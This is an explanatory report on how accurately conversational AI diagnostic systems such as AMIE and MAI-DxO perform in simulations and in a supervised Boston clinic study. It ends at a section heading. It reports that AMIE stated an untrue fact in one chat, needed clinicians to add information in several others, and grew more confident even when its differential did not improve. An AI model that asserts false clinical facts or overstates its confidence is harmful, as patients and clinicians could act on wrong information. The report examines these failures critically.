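# AI-assisted diagnostic dialogue in clinical practice: reliability and the risk of misdiagnosis

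## What is AI-assisted diagnostic dialogue, and what counts as a misdiagnosis?

A diagnostic dialogue is an exchange of several turns in which an AI system gathers clinical information from a patient or clinician and proposes diagnoses. Current systems run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and produce written answers. The exchange usually produces a differential diagnosis, which is a ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms.

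These systems interview patients before a visit, advise or check clinicians, or answer patients who consult a chatbot on their own. All three uses may rely on the same model, but they differ in who sees the list of possible diagnoses and who can correct it.

### One patient, three arrangements

For the past week, a hypothetical 56-year-old bus driver has felt tightness in his chest when he climbs stairs. He may have angina (chest discomfort from too little blood reaching the heart muscle), acid reflux, a strained muscle or something rarer.

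Suppose first that the driver books an urgent appointment, the clinic's triage staff judge that he can safely wait for it, and he chats with an AI from home in the meantime. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with 100 adults at a primary care clinic in Boston, using Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). At the end of the chat, the driver would see a list of possible diagnoses, worded as things to raise with his doctor, up to five days before anyone examined him. The doctor would get the transcript and an automatic summary before the visit, then examine him and decide. In Boston, a physician watched every chat live and spoke with the patient afterwards, which an ordinary clinic could hardly afford to do. In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they said they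 had not had a chance to look at the transcript or summary.

In the second arrangement, the driver doesn't use the AI himself. His doctor takes the history, types a short summary and asks an LLM what else it could be. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis* (Barish, Auerbach and Ranji, 2026) advises hospital doctors who do this to form an opinion first, remove identifying details, ask for a ranked list of diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, and then check the claims against a trusted reference. The physician remains responsible for the decision. The model has only the doctor's summary to work from, so if the doctor doesn't mention the stairs, the list will probably be worse. Other software reads the record as the clinician fills it in and raises a warning when something looks wrong. Both approaches rely on the doctor's judgment as the safeguard, and automation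 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny, can weaken that judgment.

The driver might instead ask ChatGPT at home. Nobody else sees the answer, and he alone decides whether to call an ambulance, book an appointment or take an antacid. The obvious danger is under-triage, meaning advice to seek less urgent care than his condition needs. A clinician may still hear about the conversation later. Jeffries (2026) reported in *‘That’s what ChatGPT told me’* that Mayo Clinic and Cedars-Sinai, two large American hospital systems, are adapting to patients who arrive with diagnoses and questions from AI. Almost a quarter of the Boston participants had used a chatbot for their own health before they joined the study.

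### How the software takes a history

AMIE is a useful example because Brodeur and colleagues describe its workings in some detail. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model with no extra medical training. (After 50 conversations the team switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow, so the results pool two models.) Prompts led the model through five phases. It collected basic facts and the main complaint, then asked questions based on its current hypotheses and the information it still lacked. Next it tried to distinguish between the leading candidate diagnoses, and it summarized its understanding for the patient to correct. It presented possible diagnoses only after that, then took the patient's questions until the patient chose to stop. Throughout, the system updated a summary, a working differential, a list of missing information and a draft management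 plan. If angina is near the top of the bus driver's working differential, the system should ask whether the tightness eases when he rests.

Computers produced differentials long before this. INTERNIST-I, which researchers at the University of Pittsburgh developed in the early 1970s, was an attempt to capture the expertise of one man, the chairman of internal medicine Jack Myers, in a hand-built knowledge base. DXplain followed from Massachusetts General Hospital in 1986. A clinician enters signs, symptoms and laboratory results, and the program returns ranked diagnoses with the evidence for each and suggestions for follow-up. The symptom checker of Babylon Health, a British company that collapsed in 2023, belonged to a more openly probabilistic family. Such a program stores how common each disease is and how often each disease causes each symptom, and combines them by Bayes' rule:

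P(disease | symptoms) ∝ P(disease) × P(symptoms | disease)

Reflux is common, which raises its score for the driver, but tightness that comes with exertion is much more typical of angina, which favors angina over reflux.

The older programs needed findings in a vocabulary that their builders had fixed. An LLM can interpret a patient's own words, such as "like a belt done up too tight", and ask follow-up questions about them. However, its errors are harder to trace. If a rule-based or probabilistic program ranks reflux too high, an engineer can find the number responsible and change it. An LLM has no such number to look up, because its associations are spread over billions of parameters that nobody set by hand.

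### Missed, delayed, wrong

Researchers have never settled on one definition of diagnostic error, and the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) lists several. Graber and colleagues call a diagnosis *delayed* if sufficient information was available earlier, *wrong* if a clinician made another diagnosis before the correct one, and *missed* if nobody ever made it. If a patient's heart tracing shows the problem on Monday but nobody reads it until Thursday, the diagnosis is delayed. If he takes reflux tablets for a month before anyone considers his heart, the diagnosis is both wrong and delayed, since the categories can overlap. If he never gets an explanation, the diagnosis is missed.

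Singh and colleagues define error more narrowly, as a missed opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis on the evidence available, whether or not the patient came to harm. Under their definition, a case that no reasonable doctor could have recognised does not count as an error. The US National Academies use a broader definition that includes failure to communicate the explanation to the patient. This matters for conversational systems because a chatbot can list angina as a possible diagnosis and still leave the patient thinking he has heartburn.

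A diagnostic error can easily occur without causing harm. If the driver is told on Monday that he has reflux, returns on Wednesday and goes straight to a cardiologist, he has been misdiagnosed but may be no worse off. The proportion of errors that cause harm also depends on what counts as an error. *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?* (Newman-Toker, 2025) illustrates this most clearly with cancer. Fewer than 1% of errors may lead to serious harm when researchers count a delay of less than a month as an error, but the figure can be 25% to 50% or higher when they count only delays of more than six months. The same number of people die or lose a limb under either definition, but the number of events counted as errors changes.

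Death and permanent disability are harder to dismiss as a matter of definition. Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, estimate that diagnostic error causes about 795,000 such cases a year in the United States. Most of this research hardly counts the opposite mistake of telling people they have a disease they do not have, with the tests and treatment that follow. This gap is a concern when the tool under study produces long lists of possible diagnoses.

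### How often doctors get it wrong

An AI's error rate means little unless it can be compared with a human error rate. One of the more careful recent estimates of the human rate comes from *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026). Two internists reviewed the records of 347 patients from five Swiss hospitals in random order, using a 13-item instrument called Safer Dx. For the last item, they rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the team had missed an opportunity to make the diagnosis, and a score of 5 or more counted as an error. They found errors in 52 patients (15%) and harm in 43 of those. In 40 of the 52, the team had considered the correct diagnosis late or not at all, a lapse that an AI-generated differential diagnosis might plausibly prevent.

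The 15% figure is less certain than it looks, because the two reviewers initially disagreed about most of the cases counted as errors. Working independently from the same notes, the two doctors agreed on an error in only 18 patients. They disagreed about 48 more, and 32 of those were classed as errors after discussion with senior colleagues.

Diagnostic error rates are higher still among sicker patients. Axios' *Patients are hurt by diagnostic errors more often than you think* (2024) covered a review of nearly 2,500 records from 29 American academic hospitals, all of adults who had died or been moved to intensive care.

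| Patients | Share with an error | What counted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 6.3% | Any diagnostic error | Newman-Toker |
| Emergency departments | 5.2% | Any diagnostic error | Newman-Toker |
| US general medicine inpatients, one centre | 7.2% | Harmful errors only | Newman-Toker |
| Swiss general medicine inpatients | 15% | Any missed opportunity | Marx and colleagues |
| US inpatients who died or went to intensive care | 23% | Missed or delayed diagnosis | Axios |

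Even the two studies of general medicine inpatients are hard to reconcile. Counting only harmful errors lowers the Swiss figure to 12%, still well above the other study's 7.2%. Marx and colleagues suggest that their review process and broader definition explain part of the difference, and that their sample had more patients with psychiatric or cognitive disorders than the hospitals' overall patient population.

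Average error rates also hide differences between diseases. According to Newman-Toker, doctors now miss only 1% to 2% of heart attacks, thanks to new tests, chest pain protocols and financial incentives. Emergency departments misdiagnose stroke about eleven times as often as heart attack. An AI that missed 5% of heart attacks would look acceptable next to the figures in the table, but it would do much worse than the doctors the bus driver would see.

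All these figures may be too low, because chart review can only find what somebody wrote down. In two emergency department studies that Newman-Toker cites, researchers who followed patients prospectively and telephoned them found 18 times as many harmful diagnostic events, and 27 times as many deaths from misdiagnosis, as chart review had found at the same hospitals. A trial that follows its AI group closely therefore should not take its human baseline from a chart review. It needs its own comparison group, followed equally closely.

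### Scoring a list

The usual score for a differential is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k on the list. In Boston, AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 55 of 98 patients (56%). A match appeared among the first three suggestions for 73 patients (75%) and among the first seven for 88 (90%). Brodeur and colleagues counted a suggestion as correct if it was exact or "very close, but not exact".

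A longer list can only raise the score, so comparing a top-7 figure from one study with a top-1 figure from another doesn't show which system is better. The measure also ignores everything on the list except the correct diagnosis. If the driver does have reflux, a list that puts reflux first and includes no heart conditions gets full marks, though few doctors would endorse it. A diagnosis's rank doesn't show how confident the system is, or whether its stated confidence is reliable, which is called calibration.

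The reference standard is the diagnosis that a study treats as true, together with the way the researchers established it. In Boston, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read each chart eight weeks after the visit and settled on the most reasonable final diagnosis. A scan, laboratory result or other test supported that diagnosis for 46 patients. The other 52 had no such confirmation, often because urgent care complaints tend to clear up on their own. If the driver's tightness fades and his doctor has written "muscle strain", the study counts muscle strain as the correct diagnosis, though nobody will ever know whether it was.

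The doctor who wrote "muscle strain" had received AMIE's list beforehand. In cases without a test, AMIE may therefore have influenced the diagnosis that the researchers later used to grade it. AMIE scored somewhat higher in these cases, but they may also have been easier, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

Hospital billing codes are a cheaper standard, but they have other faults. In *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients* (2025), Sarvari and Al-fagih, both at the medical AI company Rhazes AI, tested a range of LLMs on 1,000 hospital admissions and treated the codes as the correct diagnoses. The data lacked patients' histories, physical examinations and electrocardiograms, so they excluded any diagnosis that a second LLM judged impossible to infer without them. Gemini 2.5 found 97.4% of the remaining diagnoses. The study did not score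 false alarms, because a patient may have a condition that was not coded.

### From exam questions to patients

Studies test diagnostic AI on material that can be roughly ranked by difficulty, and performance on easier material is a poor guide to performance on harder material. The easiest are exam questions and vignettes, which are written case descriptions that stand in for a patient. Published case reports are harder because they contain distractions. In one comparison that Sarvari and Al-fagih describe, GPT-4 answered 87% of 109 practice questions for the US medical licensing exam correctly, but its list of possible diagnoses was adequate for only 75% of 63 case reports. Real patient records are messier still, but as with the other material, someone else has already gathered the facts.

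Simulated consultations with trained actors remove that help, since the AI has to ask for information. But the actors still have a script and a known diagnosis, unlike real patients. A study like the Boston one shows whether the conversation works with real patients. However, it was a single-arm study, with no comparison group of patients who went without the AI, so it cannot show whether AMIE made care better or worse. That takes a randomised trial, ideally one that measures patient outcomes as well as what the doctors wrote down. Marx and colleagues cite a cluster-randomised trial of a computerised tool that generated differential diagnoses for emergency patients, which found no improvement in diagnostic quality.

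Finding no adverse events in a small study with real patients can also be falsely reassuring. The supervising physicians in Boston did not have to stop any of the 100 chats on safety grounds. If the true chance of such an event is p per chat, the chance of seeing none in n independent chats is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval after zero events in n cases. This is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting operations without complications.

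For the Boston study, the upper limit on the rate of safety stops, in which a supervisor halts the conversation, is 3%. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, so a chat before each one would have led to about 44 stops at that rate. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand would take 3,000 chats without a stop. Even then, it would apply only to safety stops, the event the researchers counted, and only to patients like those they enrolled. Triage staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere, so there may have been no heart attacks among the 100 patients for the AI to miss.

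## How accurately do these systems diagnose in simulated consultations?

In simulated consultations, AI systems have repeatedly diagnosed more accurately than doctors, in one test by more than two to one. A simulation can include as many heart attacks as its designers want, while a hundred urgent care patients may not include any. The designers also know the correct diagnosis in advance and can test doctors on the same cases under the same rules. Whether the AI systems' lead would carry over to a clinic depends on who the doctors were, what the rules let them use, and how they received the facts of each case.

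### An actor or a case file

One of the two main designs comes from medical schools. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a student interviews a trained actor who has learned a patient's story, and examiners grade the interview. An actor playing the bus driver, for example, would know that his tightness comes on when he climbs stairs and fades when he stops. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin et al., 2026) describes the OSCE as the most common way to evaluate clinical dialogue and reports that licensing exams around the world use it. AI researchers keep the actor but move the interview to a text chat with either a doctor or a model.

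The other design replaces the actor with a written case that software releases piece by piece. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes SDBench, a benchmark of this type built at Microsoft from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The participant, human or AI, starts with two or three sentences about the patient and at each turn can ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals only what the participant asks for. Participants have to name the test they want, because a request for "blood work" is too vague.

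The first version of the Gatekeeper replied "not available" when the published case didn't mention a test, so players could tell they had departed from the original doctors' approach. The Gatekeeper now makes up a plausible result instead. When physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, they flagged eight as possibly problematic and concluded that none leaked the diagnosis. Another model grades the final answer from 1 to 5, and a 4 counts as correct because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

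### AMIE and the actors

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study using patient actors. It tested a version of AMIE that Google had built on PaLM 2, a much older model than the Gemini 2.5 used in the Boston clinic. The researchers trained AMIE on medical questions, records and real conversations, and on simulated consultations in which one model played the doctor, another played the patient and a critic suggested improvements.

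The study used 159 scenarios from Canada, the UK and India. For each one, an actor held two text consultations in random order, one with AMIE and one with one of 20 primary care physicians, without knowing which was which. AMIE and the physician then each submitted a differential diagnosis, which three specialists graded. AMIE's first suggestion was correct in 78% of scenarios and the physicians' in 66%, according to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine* that collects such results. The correct diagnosis was among the top three suggestions in 90% of scenarios for AMIE and 76% for the physicians.

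The raters also preferred AMIE's manner. Actors scored it higher on 25 of 26 qualities and specialists on 30 of 32. The specialists saw no significant difference on the other two, which were whether the advice to escalate care was appropriate and whether the answer contained invented facts. Those two probably matter more than most of the others for a man who may have angina.

Tu and colleagues also investigated the source of AMIE's diagnostic lead by giving it the transcripts of the doctors' consultations and asking for a differential diagnosis. AMIE did about as well as it had from its own conversations, and better than the doctors had from the same transcripts. So its advantage came from interpreting the answers better, not from asking better questions.

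Several features of the study make the result somewhat less convincing. The doctors had only two practice sessions in an unfamiliar chat format. AMIE wrote much longer replies, which raters may have taken as a sign of care. It always listed ten diagnoses, while the doctors listed about five on average. This helps AMIE when longer lists are scored, but it can't explain the lead on the first suggestion. When an automated grader replaced the specialists, the trend held, but the difference was statistically significant only when at least the top four suggestions were counted.

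Google has since repeated the format with newer models. Saab and colleagues (2026) let actors share skin photographs, heart tracings and documents with a version based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that the correct diagnosis was among this version's top three in 80% of consultations, compared with 68% for 19 primary care physicians.

Liévin and colleagues studied how well AMIE, a system using a fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, planned care after diagnosis. They compared it with 21 primary care physicians in 100 scenarios, each running over several visits. One part of the system talked to the patient. Another searched clinical guidelines, wrote four draft plans and merged them into a final one, all in about 80 seconds. The physicians also had access to guidelines. AMIE's plan for the first visit was appropriate overall in 95% of scenarios, compared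 with 72% for the physicians' plans.

This score measures management, so it provides little direct evidence about misdiagnosis. A cautious plan can be appropriate while the diagnosis is still open, and a poor plan can follow a correct diagnosis. The lead also looks less certain given the Boston study, in which blinded raters found no significant difference between AMIE's plans and those of the patients' own doctors.

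### One model, five roles

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is a procedure in which another developer's language model plays five doctors in turn. Dr. Hypothesis lists the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities and updates the list after every finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis to guard against anchoring, or keeping an early diagnosis after later evidence should have changed it. Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests, and Dr. Checklist catches invalid test names and contradictions. The panel then asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

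*顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the Chinese technology column 字母榜, describes a case in which GPT-5 did better inside MAI-DxO than on its own. The patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. On its own, GPT-5 ordered a string of tests for a nerve disorder and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. Inside MAI-DxO, it connected the gum and tooth problems with a past gastric bypass and a diet almost without fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

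The peer-reviewed version of the study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. MAI-DxO solved 83% of the 304 journal cases. Physicians solved 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The more detailed figures from 字母榜 put the headline in proportion:

| Who took the cases | Correct diagnosis | Estimated cost per case |
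|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| Physicians with references | about 36% | $4,725 |

Most of the accuracy evidently comes from GPT-5. The panel of five added about four percentage points and cut costs by roughly a third, but it was still more expensive than the physicians. Only the version with a budget, which could cancel tests after seeing the price, was both more accurate and less expensive than the physicians. The dollar figures are rough because Nori and colleagues, in their 2025 preprint, took test prices from one American health system's 2023 list and added $300 for each visit.

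The conditions the doctors worked under matter at least as much. The preprint included 21 doctors, 17 from primary care and four hospital generalists. They could not consult outside sources, and search engines were banned because the cases and their answers are online. They spent about 12 minutes on each case and got 20% right, which was the basis for Microsoft's claim that its system was four times as accurate as physicians. In the *Science* version, access to references alone raised the physicians' score by 14 points.

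The generalists still worked alone, and no specialists took part, although a generalist would normally refer cases like the journal's. Nori and colleagues raise this problem themselves and ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. A single doctor is the right comparison for a remote clinic with nobody to refer to. The 83% to 36% result has very little relevance to a teaching hospital, which would not leave a baffling case to one generalist with a textbook.

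The models may also have seen these cases in training. To check for this, the preprint held back the 56 most recent cases, most of which were published after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the rest, so memorization is unlikely to explain much of its score.

### Emergency department records

Rare, puzzling cases don't represent the ordinary patients these tools are meant for, so several teams have used emergency department records. Microsoft added 325 emergency cases to its benchmark, and MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of them correctly, compared with 47% for physicians.

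In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2026), which is separate from the AMIE study in Boston, Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 model on 76 real cases. They graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and hospital admission, according to The Public's Radio's *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors*, and compared them with those of two experienced physicians. In one case, the model correctly suspected that a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, explained the patient's condition, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

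At triage, where information is scarcest, o1 named the exact diagnosis or something very close in 67.1% of cases, compared with a human figure of 55.3%. The difference amounts to nine of the 76 patients, so the size of the lead is quite uncertain. The model worked from text alone, without scans or seeing the patient. David Reich, the chief clinical officer of Mount Sinai Health System in New York, told TechSpot that it was "quite accurate, possibly ready for prime time". He thought the open question was how to bring it into clinical work in a way that improves care.

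In a third test, the AI had to request procedures as well as make a diagnosis. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026), Ferber and colleagues put GPT-4o and o1-preview into a simulated record system with 574 past emergency cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that on the 311 cases that ten physicians also attempted, the AI reached 87.8% accuracy and the physicians 78.1%. The AI requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures and the physicians 38.3%. However, the cases covered only eight diagnoses, and a program generated the patients' side of the conversation from discharge summaries. These summaries are written at the end of a hospital stay, when the diagnosis is usually known, so their clues are likely to be clearer than what a patient says on arrival.

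The doctors' scores in these tests do not measure how often working doctors make errors. Physicians failed on 53% of Microsoft's emergency cases, while Newman-Toker puts diagnostic error in real emergency departments at under 6%. A doctor at work can examine the patient, ask a colleague, wait for a result and admit someone without a firm diagnosis, and none of that counts as an error if the delay was reasonable. A benchmark requires one named disease, so a 33-point lead on it does not mean 33 fewer misdiagnoses per hundred patients.

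### Reading a case and taking a history

In a conversation, unlike a vignette, the system can fail to ask for a fact it needs. Suppose one fact decides the case, such as whether the driver's tightness comes on with effort. Then:

P(correct) = P(asks) × P(correct | fact known) + P(doesn't ask) × P(correct | fact missing)

Take a model that is right 90% of the time with the fact and 40% without it. If it asks in 80% of conversations, its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80%. The same model would score 90% on the vignette. (These numbers are invented, but the loss works this way whatever they are.)

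Liévin and colleagues report that in automated tests with AI agents, the accuracy of general-purpose models "falls considerably" when the models must collect the information themselves. They don't say by how much, and they describe LLMs' ability to gather facts as hotly debated.

Microsoft's results are indirect evidence of how far the problem persists in a stronger model. GPT-5 has the same medical knowledge alone as it has inside MAI-DxO, and both versions faced the same cases, but GPT-5 alone missed the scurvy. At least some of its failures must therefore come from the questions it asked and the tests it chose, or from settling on an answer too early, rather than from gaps in its knowledge. In the preprint, the panel added an average of 11 points across the older models, and the weakest models gained the most. This is consistent with a drop that shrinks but doesn't disappear as models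 improve. The evidence is weak, though, because the panel changes how the model reasons as well as what it asks, and neither version read the cases as complete vignettes. GPT-5 also dates from 2025, so the size of the drop in 2026 models is unknown.

Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues found that LLMs were highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis but poorer at producing a differential, as HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reported. This weakness matters for a system that interviews patients, which needs a good differential early on to choose its next questions, although the finding does not measure how much accuracy drops from vignette to conversation.

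### What a simulation can and can't stand in for

The developers have good reasons to test in simulation first. If an untested model misses a simulated heart attack, no patient is harmed. Researchers can rerun the same 304 cases when a better model is released, whereas a clinical trial may take so long that its model is obsolete when the results appear. Simulation also allows a cleaner comparison than a clinic does, because the AI and the doctor are tested on the same patient with the same story. The reference standard is also firmer than in a clinic. In Boston, more than half of the final diagnoses were not supported by a test result.

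That control makes the consultations less realistic, starting with the patients. An actor has learned the story, and the Gatekeeper has the whole file and answers in clinical language. Neither forgets when the pain began or leaves out the drinking, as a real patient might. In a fully simulated experiment, Tu and colleagues found that AMIE handled many patient personalities but diagnosed less accurately when the patient had low English literacy. Such patients may include many of those who would benefit most from a free, unhurried interview.

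The text consultations include no physical examination. SDBench supplies examination findings on request, but they are already interpreted, so the player never has to decide whether a faint heart murmur is really there. Nori and colleagues set no limit on session length or the number of tests, and results came back at once. In an emergency department, a scan may take hours or be unavailable at night, and the patient can get worse during the wait. The actor studies also leave out the local medical record, which might hold an earlier heart tracing that would show whether an abnormality is new.

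These simulations do not reflect how often disease occurs in real patients, which is their most serious omission for assessing the risk of misdiagnosis. SDBench's journal cases include no healthy patients or harmless complaints, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. In the first AMIE study, only ten of the 159 scenarios mainly described patients with no new worrying diagnosis, although most of the work in primary care is ruling disease out.

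The share of a system's alarms that are correct depends on how common the disease is among the people tested, even when the system tells people with and without the disease apart equally well. Suppose a system detects 90% of serious heart disease and raises a false alarm in 10% of people who don't have it. If half the cases in a test set have heart disease, 90% of its alarms are correct. In a clinic where one patient in a hundred has it, only about 8% are correct, and the other 92% lead to unnecessary tests.

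Microsoft plans to try MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. EconoTimes reported that the company had not given a start date when the *Science* paper came out.

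## What happened when an AI interviewed real patients before their appointments?

Microsoft's planned trial at Beth Israel Deaconess would follow one that Google has already run there. Between April and November 2025, Google's AMIE interviewed patients of Healthcare Associates, the hospital's primary care practice, up to five days before their urgent care visits. Brodeur and colleagues released the results as a preprint in March 2026, and *The Lancet* published the peer-reviewed version in October. The interviews went smoothly, and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses usually included the right one. It is much less clear whether the interviews improved anyone's diagnosis, because every patient in the study had one. A far larger randomised trial in China had a comparison group, but its researchers didn't check whether the diagnoses were correct.

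### From 1,452 visits to 98 patients

The practice has about 40,000 patients. Participants had to be adults already registered there, with English recorded as their primary language, an online portal account and a laptop or desktop computer. They also needed a single main complaint that the clinic's triage staff had judged not to be an emergency. Brodeur and colleagues excluded pregnant patients because of restrictions from the hospital's ethics board, and mental health complaints because AMIE had not been validated for them in the earlier simulations.

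The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 140 eligible patients agreed by phone to take part. Twenty never finished the consent form, and six didn't turn up for the chat. Another 14 started the chat but were excluded: seven because of technical trouble at their end or departures from the protocol, five because the system failed, and two because they were found during the chat to be ineligible. That left 100 completed chats. Two of those patients then missed their appointments, one because state law ruled out the planned telehealth visit while the patient was outside Massachusetts, and the other because the patient had recovered. The analysis covers the remaining 98 patients, or about 7% of the scheduled visits.

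The two late exclusions involved a pregnancy and a mental health problem. In both cases, the patient really wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on the booking. A good interview should bring out such concerns, but some patients will raise these problems with an AI even if the clinic checks the booking list for them.

Each patient logged in from home and shared their screen on a video call. One of seven internists watched with camera and microphone off, and the patient knew they were watching. AMIE then went through its five phases, from basic facts to the patient's own questions. The internist had instructions to stop the chat if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, if the AI caused the patient significant distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the internist came back on the call to correct errors and answer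 concerns. The team had first tried this protocol with ten patients, then paused to read the transcripts and saw no need to change it.

Of the 100 patients, 62 had appointments with fully qualified doctors, 26 with residents (doctors still in training) and 12 with nurse practitioners. These clinicians received the transcript and summary. AMIE also wrote a management plan, but only the researchers saw it. The senior doctors who had to approve the residents' plans did not get the transcripts.

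### How often AMIE was right

AMIE scored 56% for its first suggestion, 75% for its first three and 90% for its first seven. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 98 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the 56% figure runs from about 46% to 66%.

The scores are also lower than those of an older version of AMIE tested with actors, which reached 78% for its first suggestion and 90% for its first three. The comparison is imperfect because scenario writers pick a condition and supply the clues to it, while a real patient who has been tired and dizzy for three days may have nothing that any doctor could name precisely. Still, using the simulation scores to predict accuracy in the clinic would have given too high an estimate.

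AMIE's internal notes suggest that asking more questions helped least when its early list of possible diagnoses was poor. In chats that ended with the right diagnosis, the list was already much more accurate after the first exchange than in other chats, and it improved further. In the other chats, the list didn't improve, but AMIE's confidence still rose.

Brodeur and colleagues also compared AMIE with the clinicians who saw the patients. Eight internists graded the diagnoses and management plans, three for each case, without being told which came from AMIE. The grades showed no significant difference in the quality of the differential diagnosis, or in how appropriate and safe the management plan was. The internists rated the clinicians' plans better on practicality and cost.

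In Google's own account, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) attribute that gap to the clinicians having more information. The clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record, which AMIE couldn't, and they knew their own clinic. This explanation is fair, because it is reasonable to keep more diagnoses open with less information, and each open diagnosis tends to bring another test.

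The study found no significant difference between AMIE alone and the clinicians, but with 98 patients it could easily have missed a moderate one. The clinicians also had AMIE's transcript and had often read it, so the study doesn't show what they would have concluded without it.

Blinding the graders caused another problem. AMIE usually wrote the longer list, which would have revealed its source, so the researchers cut both lists to the length of the shorter one. This was sensible for blinding, but it meant the graders didn't see the items at the bottom of AMIE's list. Patients had read those items, which were the most likely to do harm because they might lead to a sleepless night or an unnecessary scan.

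The blinding was also weaker than it looks. Graders guessed the source in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right. The paper's figure of "only 59%" is lower because it is a share of all cases, including those where graders made no guess.

Two of the three internists who settled each patient's final diagnosis later judged whether AMIE's list matched it. These graders were co-authors of the study, which Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded. They were blinded to AMIE's output when they settled the diagnoses, and judgment calls about what counts as "very close" are hard to avoid in any such study. But an outside team would have been better placed to make them.

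The final diagnosis is less certain than any of this, because no test confirmed it for 52 of the patients and the clinician may have read AMIE's list before making it. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, so how often that happened is only partly known. They had read the transcript or summary before 44 of those 60 visits.

AMIE's accuracy stayed high among the 46 patients whose diagnosis rested on a test, which is somewhat reassuring. However, a test can only confirm a disease that somebody thought to test for. If neither AMIE nor the clinician considered angina in the bus driver, nobody would order the test that finds it, and he would be diagnosed with a strained muscle and counted in the unconfirmed group. A future study could partly address this problem with little extra work by having clinicians write down their own diagnosis before they open the transcript.

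### No stops, but five or six corrections

No supervisor had to stop any of the 100 chats. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the true rate of stops is 3%, but only if the two versions of AMIE count as a single system. The team switched models after 50 chats, expecting little loss in performance. Each model therefore had only 50 chats without a stop, which gives an upper limit of 6% for each.

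Stopping a chat was also a drastic step. Supervisors could instead let it run and address problems afterwards, and the preprint mentions three occasions when they did. One supervisor asked further questions to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another explained which symptoms should send the patient to emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's statement that the date of a past operation was in the future.

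The number is higher in the *Lancet* version. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that AMIE hallucinated (stated something untrue) in one conversation and that clinical information had to be added in five. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the total at "as many as six", presumably because the hallucination may have occurred in one of those five.

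Additions in six of every hundred chats would amount to 87 chats across the clinic's 1,452 visits, though the 95% interval is wide, from about 2% to 13%, and some of the additions may have been trivial. Two of the three interventions that the preprint describes concerned emergencies, where a gap in the advice matters most. The bus driver, for example, needed to hear that tightness at rest means calling an ambulance. Without a supervisor on the line, he might not have heard it until his appointment, up to five days later.

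According to Hits Radio, one clinician later rated a conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility and the patient became anxious. Significant distress was one of the four grounds for stopping a chat, but the supervisor evidently didn't see enough of it to step in, or the patient became anxious only after the call. A count of stopped chats would have missed this case.

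Brodeur and colleagues suggest that knowing a doctor was watching probably also made patients less likely to confront AMIE with things they had read online. Such confrontations can make a language model's answers less safe.

The *Lancet* paper acknowledges that its evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the UK's Royal College of GPs, made a similar point to Hits Radio: a study in which a doctor supervised every chat and then spoke to every patient can't show how safe the chats would be without a doctor.

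### A randomised trial in western China

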